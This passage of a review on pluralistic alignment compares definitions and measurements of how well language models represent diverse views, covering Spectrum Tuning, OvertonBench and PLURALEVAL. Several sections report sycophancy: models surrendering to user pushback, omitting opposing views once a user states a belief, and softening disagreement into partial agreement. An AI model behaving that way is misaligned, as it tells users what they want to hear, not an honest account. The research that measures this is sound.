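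Steerable pluralism is harder to reconcile with repair. A user who says "answer as someone who thinks the home is right" is steering the model, and the model should comply. The daughter's demand is worded similarly. Telling an instruction from a plea for agreement takes judgment, and neither definition explains how to make that judgment.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested their score on two older models, using invented two-turn conversations. After the push, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73 per cent of 198 conversations and GPT-4o in 81 per cent of 100. These rates don't measure surrender alone, since the user's claim was broadly correct in about a third of the conversations. The repair scores are harder to trust. Claude's mean was 0.21, but with one push per conversation, the formula caps the mean at the share of second answers that scoped, which was under 12 per cent. The coding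 rule also counted ambiguous revisions as "capitulation", which would tend to inflate that category, although the paper calls its figure a lower bound.

Three outside coders decided what counted as a good reason, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that other people would decide differently. A strict coder might require peer-reviewed evidence where another would accept lived experience. The researchers suggest reporting the score under several standards, but someone would still have to choose those standards.

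### Why one model

Sorensen and colleagues define pluralism for "a single model or system". Lu and Van Kleek (2024), in *Model Plurality*, think this is too narrow. They argue that publicly available models that are much alike can spread the same arbitrary biases and even limit the concepts people think with. Adding more values to each model would not remove that danger. They propose "model plurality" instead, meaning real differences at four levels: data, architecture, fine-tuning, and the ecosystem of models people can use. They also examine the incentives that keep models similar at each level.

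A test of one model can miss the effect of many employers using it. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with the same model, and it rejects 30 per cent of them. If it always makes the same judgment, all ten employers reject the same three applicants in ten. If the employers used ten models that each rejected 30 per cent independently, an applicant's chance of rejection by all ten would be about six in a million. Real models are not independent, because many learn from similar data. This is presumably why Lu and Van Kleek want variety in that data as well as in the final stage of training. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that such "monocultures" increase unfairness, but none of their three definitions measures this problem.

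Conversely, an ecosystem can be pluralistic as a whole and still give individual users one-sided answers. If three chatbots each argued for one position on car-free streets and had 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the city's users, together they would match the residents' opinions exactly. But a resident who used only one of them would hear only one side, and might well have chosen it for that reason. A count of available models would also be misleading if nearly everyone used the same one. A workable definition would have to weight models by use and consider what each user sees.

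*Model Plurality* also aims to let new values emerge, which distributional pluralism cannot express as a goal. A model that perfectly matches today's population would not have matched it before an earlier moral change, and might slow the next one by repeating current opinion. But nobody can survey values that people don't hold yet, so it is hard to see how anyone could measure success.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) states that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with many stakeholders, but relies on its authors' other work for the argument. Even if that is true, individual models still need standards, because a person who consults one assistant about a parent's care gets little benefit from the variety of assistants elsewhere. No single developer controls the range of models available, so model plurality is a more natural goal for regulators and large buyers than for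 developers.

### Whether values can be traded off

Spizzirri argues that a fixed specification of values isn't enough to keep an AI system reliably aligned, for three reasons in combination. Data about what people choose can't show what they ought to choose, some values have no common measure (Berlin's claim), and an AI system changes the world its designers had in mind. Berlin's claim matters most for pluralism. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each a number, and if Berlin is right, no such ranking can represent human values completely. Engineers can avoid the single number by keeping a Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one value without a loss on another. But to act, a system has to choose one option from the frontier. Spizzirri sees three ways to do so: apply a hidden weighting, which brings back the common scale; choose arbitrarily, which gives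 up the claim to be aligned; or ask a person every time, which becomes impractical as decisions multiply. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had similarly argued that building any system involves political choices that put some values above others.

The argument infers too quickly that options are incomparable because the values involved are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "incommensurable" for values and calls options "incomparable" when neither is at least as good as the other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the difference with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the Pareto frontier because each offers something the other lacks, yet nobody has trouble ranking them. Value pluralism therefore causes trouble only where the options are incomparable, as in Raz's example of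 the legal and musical careers.

Even then, choosing an option need not mean ranking it first. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable alternatives can be justified. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to choose arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not between joining the Free French and staying with one's mother, the choice Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced. The care-home decision is more like the student's. Wang worries that an AI agent built to optimise can't distinguish such a choice from a tie or from a case where one option is clearly better, so it can't identify when to stop and deliberate. Wang also argues that handing decisions to a person is not enough in many settings, although a family choosing a care home usually has time for it.

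The objection mostly doesn't apply to a model that only presents views. Spizzirri accepts that a system can represent incommensurable values without ranking them, and says the problem arises when the system acts. An Overton-pluralistic answer about the care home has to mention one view first, but this doesn't give that view more weight. However, the decision to present views at all favours the daughter's independence over, say, her relief at being told what to do, and a critic could call that a ranking. If Hsieh is right, the designers can justify the decision without claiming to have measured one value against the other.

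Of the other two definitions, the distributional one avoids this problem, because the model copies how often people give each answer and doesn't need to weigh the values behind them. A steerable model also avoids it when the user names one value, but if the user names two that conflict, the model has to find a balance or ask for one. Sorensen and colleagues concede that their trade-off steerable benchmarks are incompatible with incommensurable values, as is "most of machine learning". Their multi-objective benchmark avoids the problem as long as nobody merges the separate scores into one.

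So the objection applies mainly to reward models and to agents that act on people's behalf. For these, Spizzirri recommends an open specification, in which the system's values and the concepts behind them keep developing through its dealings with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a system can be built. It might help when a word like "consent" changes its meaning because users have come to trust an assistant too much, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing between incomparable options. If the care home needs an answer by Friday, an agent acting for the family has to accept the place or turn it down, even if its values can still change.

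## What experiments and surveys found when the definitions were measured

### Before and after post-training

Researchers first tested whether post-training makes a model less pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues gave survey questions to base models and their post-trained versions, then compared how often the models chose each option with how often people did. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the people's shares, Q the model's shares and M the average of the two, the distance is

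√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how badly M predicts answers that follow P. Like total variation distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1. In the car-free example, a model that always chose broad expansion would be at a distance of 0.56 from the residents' answers.

The distance between the survey answers of Gemma 7B, a small Google model, and those of American respondents rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that standard alignment "might reduce distributional pluralism". But survey options are fixed, and a model's choice among them doesn't show what it would write if a user asked for advice.

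Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, replied that a model's answers can become more alike while each one covers more views. They collected five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics from Llama 2 7B and from Llama 2 Chat, its post-trained version. GPT-4 labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's gave both. The chat model's five answers to a question also agreed with one another more often, shared more words (an overlap of 0.36 against 0.17, where 1 means the same vocabulary) and were about eleven times as long. By the Roadmap's definitions, post-training had made Llama 2 less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

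Some of the lost variety was worthless. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's answers was and how much of it the chat model's answer already contained. Base answers with new content tended to be rated unhelpful, and one was a block of computer data. This fits Wu and Bodhwani's warning that a wide spread of answers may reflect a model's uncertainty rather than real disagreement among people.

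However, the label "both" is a crude measure. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that yes-or-no questions are unrealistic, since people usually hold more than two views. One of the 434 questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Giving both sides there would be false balance, but the tally would count the answer as pluralistic.

### Steering from examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, October 2025) tested steering, which neither of the previous two experiments did, using examples instead of instructions. In a typical task, a model sees several of one person's survey answers and has to predict that person's next answer. To do well, it has to rely on those answers over its own default. The researchers collected more than 90 such tasks and compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

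Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. (These counts add up to 75, not 76.) Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On ordinary capability tests, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so the models hadn't simply become worse at learning from examples.

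Accuracy understates the damage because it depends only on the model's top choice. The researchers also measured loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the answer the person chose. Gemma's results on individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, show the difference between the two measures. The last column converts loss into a probability, e^(−loss).

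| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy | Loss | Typical probability given to the person's real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 22% |
| Post-trained | 40.4% | 4.10 | 2% |
| Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 26% |

The post-trained model predicted answers almost as well as the base model, but it gave far too much probability to its predictions and very little to the other answers people chose. Using it to estimate how opinion divides would give badly misleading results.

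The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts again from the base model. Each training example contains a task description followed by many outputs in random order, such as one person's survey answers. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It has just the description when predicting the first output, so the best prediction gives each plausible answer the right probability. It can then improve later predictions by adjusting to the answers it has already seen. The model sees the training data only once, which helps keep its probabilities realistic.

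On tasks from new data sources, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved less, with the tuned models matching the base models in 10 comparisons, beating them in 3 and doing worse in 2. *Spectrum Tuning* also reports that the method produced a wider range of valid outputs and matched target populations more closely.

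This makes it a promising tool for simulating surveys. It is less clear whether it would help a chatbot, because the training data contain no ordinary chat and the tests don't measure how useful the model is as an assistant. Predicting a person's answers also differs somewhat from steerable pluralism as the Roadmap defined it. A model might accurately predict how a disabled resident would vote on car-free streets and still make a poor case for that resident's priorities.

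### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues based OvertonBench, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, on people's own judgments. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political and 45 were about everyday values, including "Should children look after parents in their old age?" For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

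An algorithm adapted from Polis, a tool for mapping public opinion, uses these votes to group people who voted alike, and each group counts as holding one view. The political questions produced about ten groups each, and the others about seven. A model covers a view if the average rating from the people who hold that view is at least 4. The model's OvertonScore is the fraction of views it covers, averaged over the questions. A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it.

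On gun control, the votes produced six views. An answer that covers only the view that laws should be stricter (61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (5 per cent) scores 2/6, or 0.33. Its weighted score is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores. The other seven models covered none of the six views.

About 60 people answered each question, so roughly three of them held the mixed position. Some groups were smaller. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four views, and only one participant (1.7 per cent) held it. In the unweighted score, that view counts as much as the largest group's. One participant in 60 is weak evidence that a view belongs in the Roadmap's window.

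The mean score across the eight models, adjusted for differences between questions, was 0.39, and individual models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to 0.687, so nearly a third of the views were missing from every model's answer. The models' ranking depended heavily on the topic. On politics, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on everyday values, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

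The weighted scores are harder to explain. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups contain more varied ratings, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Their formal definition is more lenient than that threshold, requiring only that most holders of a view feel represented. If three of a view's five holders rated an answer 5 and two rated it 1, most would feel represented, but the average would be 3.4 and the view would count as missing.

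They also compared coverage with perceived neutrality, using an earlier study in which people judged pairs of AI answers for political slant. On the 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. But only seven models appeared in both studies, and with so few, unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. A trade-off between coverage and neutrality is still plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views.

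All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested three newer models on the political questions, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated them. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini from human ratings. The newest of these models came out in November 2025, so the scores don't cover models released in 2026.

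The predicted scores are also less reliable than their reported rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores suggests. That figure came from replacing one model's human ratings at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking were still human. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores listed in the paper gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in the human ratings. Small errors can easily change the order because the models' scores are close together, but the three newer scores are still too uncertain to show whether coverage is improving.

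Training a model for coverage seems to help. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a small Qwen model for listing perspectives that matched a reference set and didn't repeat one another. Its average score on an automated coverage test rose from 16.6 to 46.7 per cent. Simply asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised the score to 27.2 per cent. They report that results on OvertonBench also supported the method. The reference perspectives in the main test were written by machine and reviewed by people, so the large gain there doesn't show that people who hold those views would feel represented.

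### When the user states a belief

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model knows what the reader thinks, which the models in OvertonBench did not. Their method, PLURALEVAL, draws its views from about 1,200 discussions in Reddit forums about economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute. They split the comments into single opinions and group the similar ones. Then they ask a model to list opinions that people might hold, and a second model checks how many of the groups the list covers.

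Coverage fell when the prompt stated the user's belief, even though the prompt also asked for a range of opinions, mainly because the models left out opposing views. This supports the worry behind the repair-based definition, that a model can seem pluralistic until the prompt reveals what the user wants to hear.

In replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues described a related test that gives some idea of the size of the effect. GPT-4.1 had to say which of two opinions in a personal-dispute discussion had received more votes. It was right 77.4 per cent of the time without a stated belief and 71.2 per cent with one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test measured how well the model judged popularity, not coverage, and Reddit's users are more male than the general population.

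The second model's checks agreed with human raters on 80 per cent of 100 test pairs, and most of its errors were lenient, such as accepting an opinion that was related but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the checker is lenient towards all of them. But leniency may hide part of the fall. If a model that knows the user's belief gives a weakened version of the opposing view, the checker could still count that view as covered.

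One reviewer asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a rater would need to know every view in the crowd to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking participants only about their own views, but this required recruiting over a thousand people.

Newer models also change their stance to suit the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were more agreeable or non-committal when replying to a user directly than when assessing the same opinion independently, and they often softened disagreement into partial agreement. They considered many of the opinions they had disagreed with problematic, such as misinformation. The test by Lake and colleagues would label a model "both" if its answer changed from "this is false"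 to "there are points on both sides", even though the change was only a matter of politeness.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Lake and colleagues found that a post-trained model usually gives both sides, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that post-trained models represent only about two fifths of the views people hold. Both findings can be true of the same answer. Suppose a model says that some people feel a duty to care for elderly parents while others put their own lives first. GPT-4 would label this "both". But the participants might form six groups, including people whose sense of duty is religious and people who think the state should pay for care. If these and two other groups gave the answer a 3 because it left out their reasons, it would cover two of the six views and score 0.33.

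The judges also look for different things. GPT-4 checked whether a position appeared in the text, and models aren't fully reliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. For example, a model might count the concession in "Care homes are safer, but a parent belongs with family" as a second viewpoint, although the writer grants the point only to argue against it.

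People's ratings have a different weakness, which is that a participant who gives an answer a 2 may mean either that it left out their view or that it mentioned their view and then favoured another. Poole-Dayan and colleagues hope to study whether length and hedging also affect ratings. OvertonBench also can't penalise an answer for including views that nobody holds.

Lake and colleagues measured how post-training changed models' answers, but OvertonBench included no base models, so its mean of 0.39 can't show whether post-training raised or lowered coverage. Base models would probably score lower, given how often Llama 2's base version took one side or gave an unhelpful answer, but participants would have to rate both versions of the same models to confirm this. A reviewer of PLURALEVAL suggested a similar comparison, and Mundada and colleagues left it for future work.
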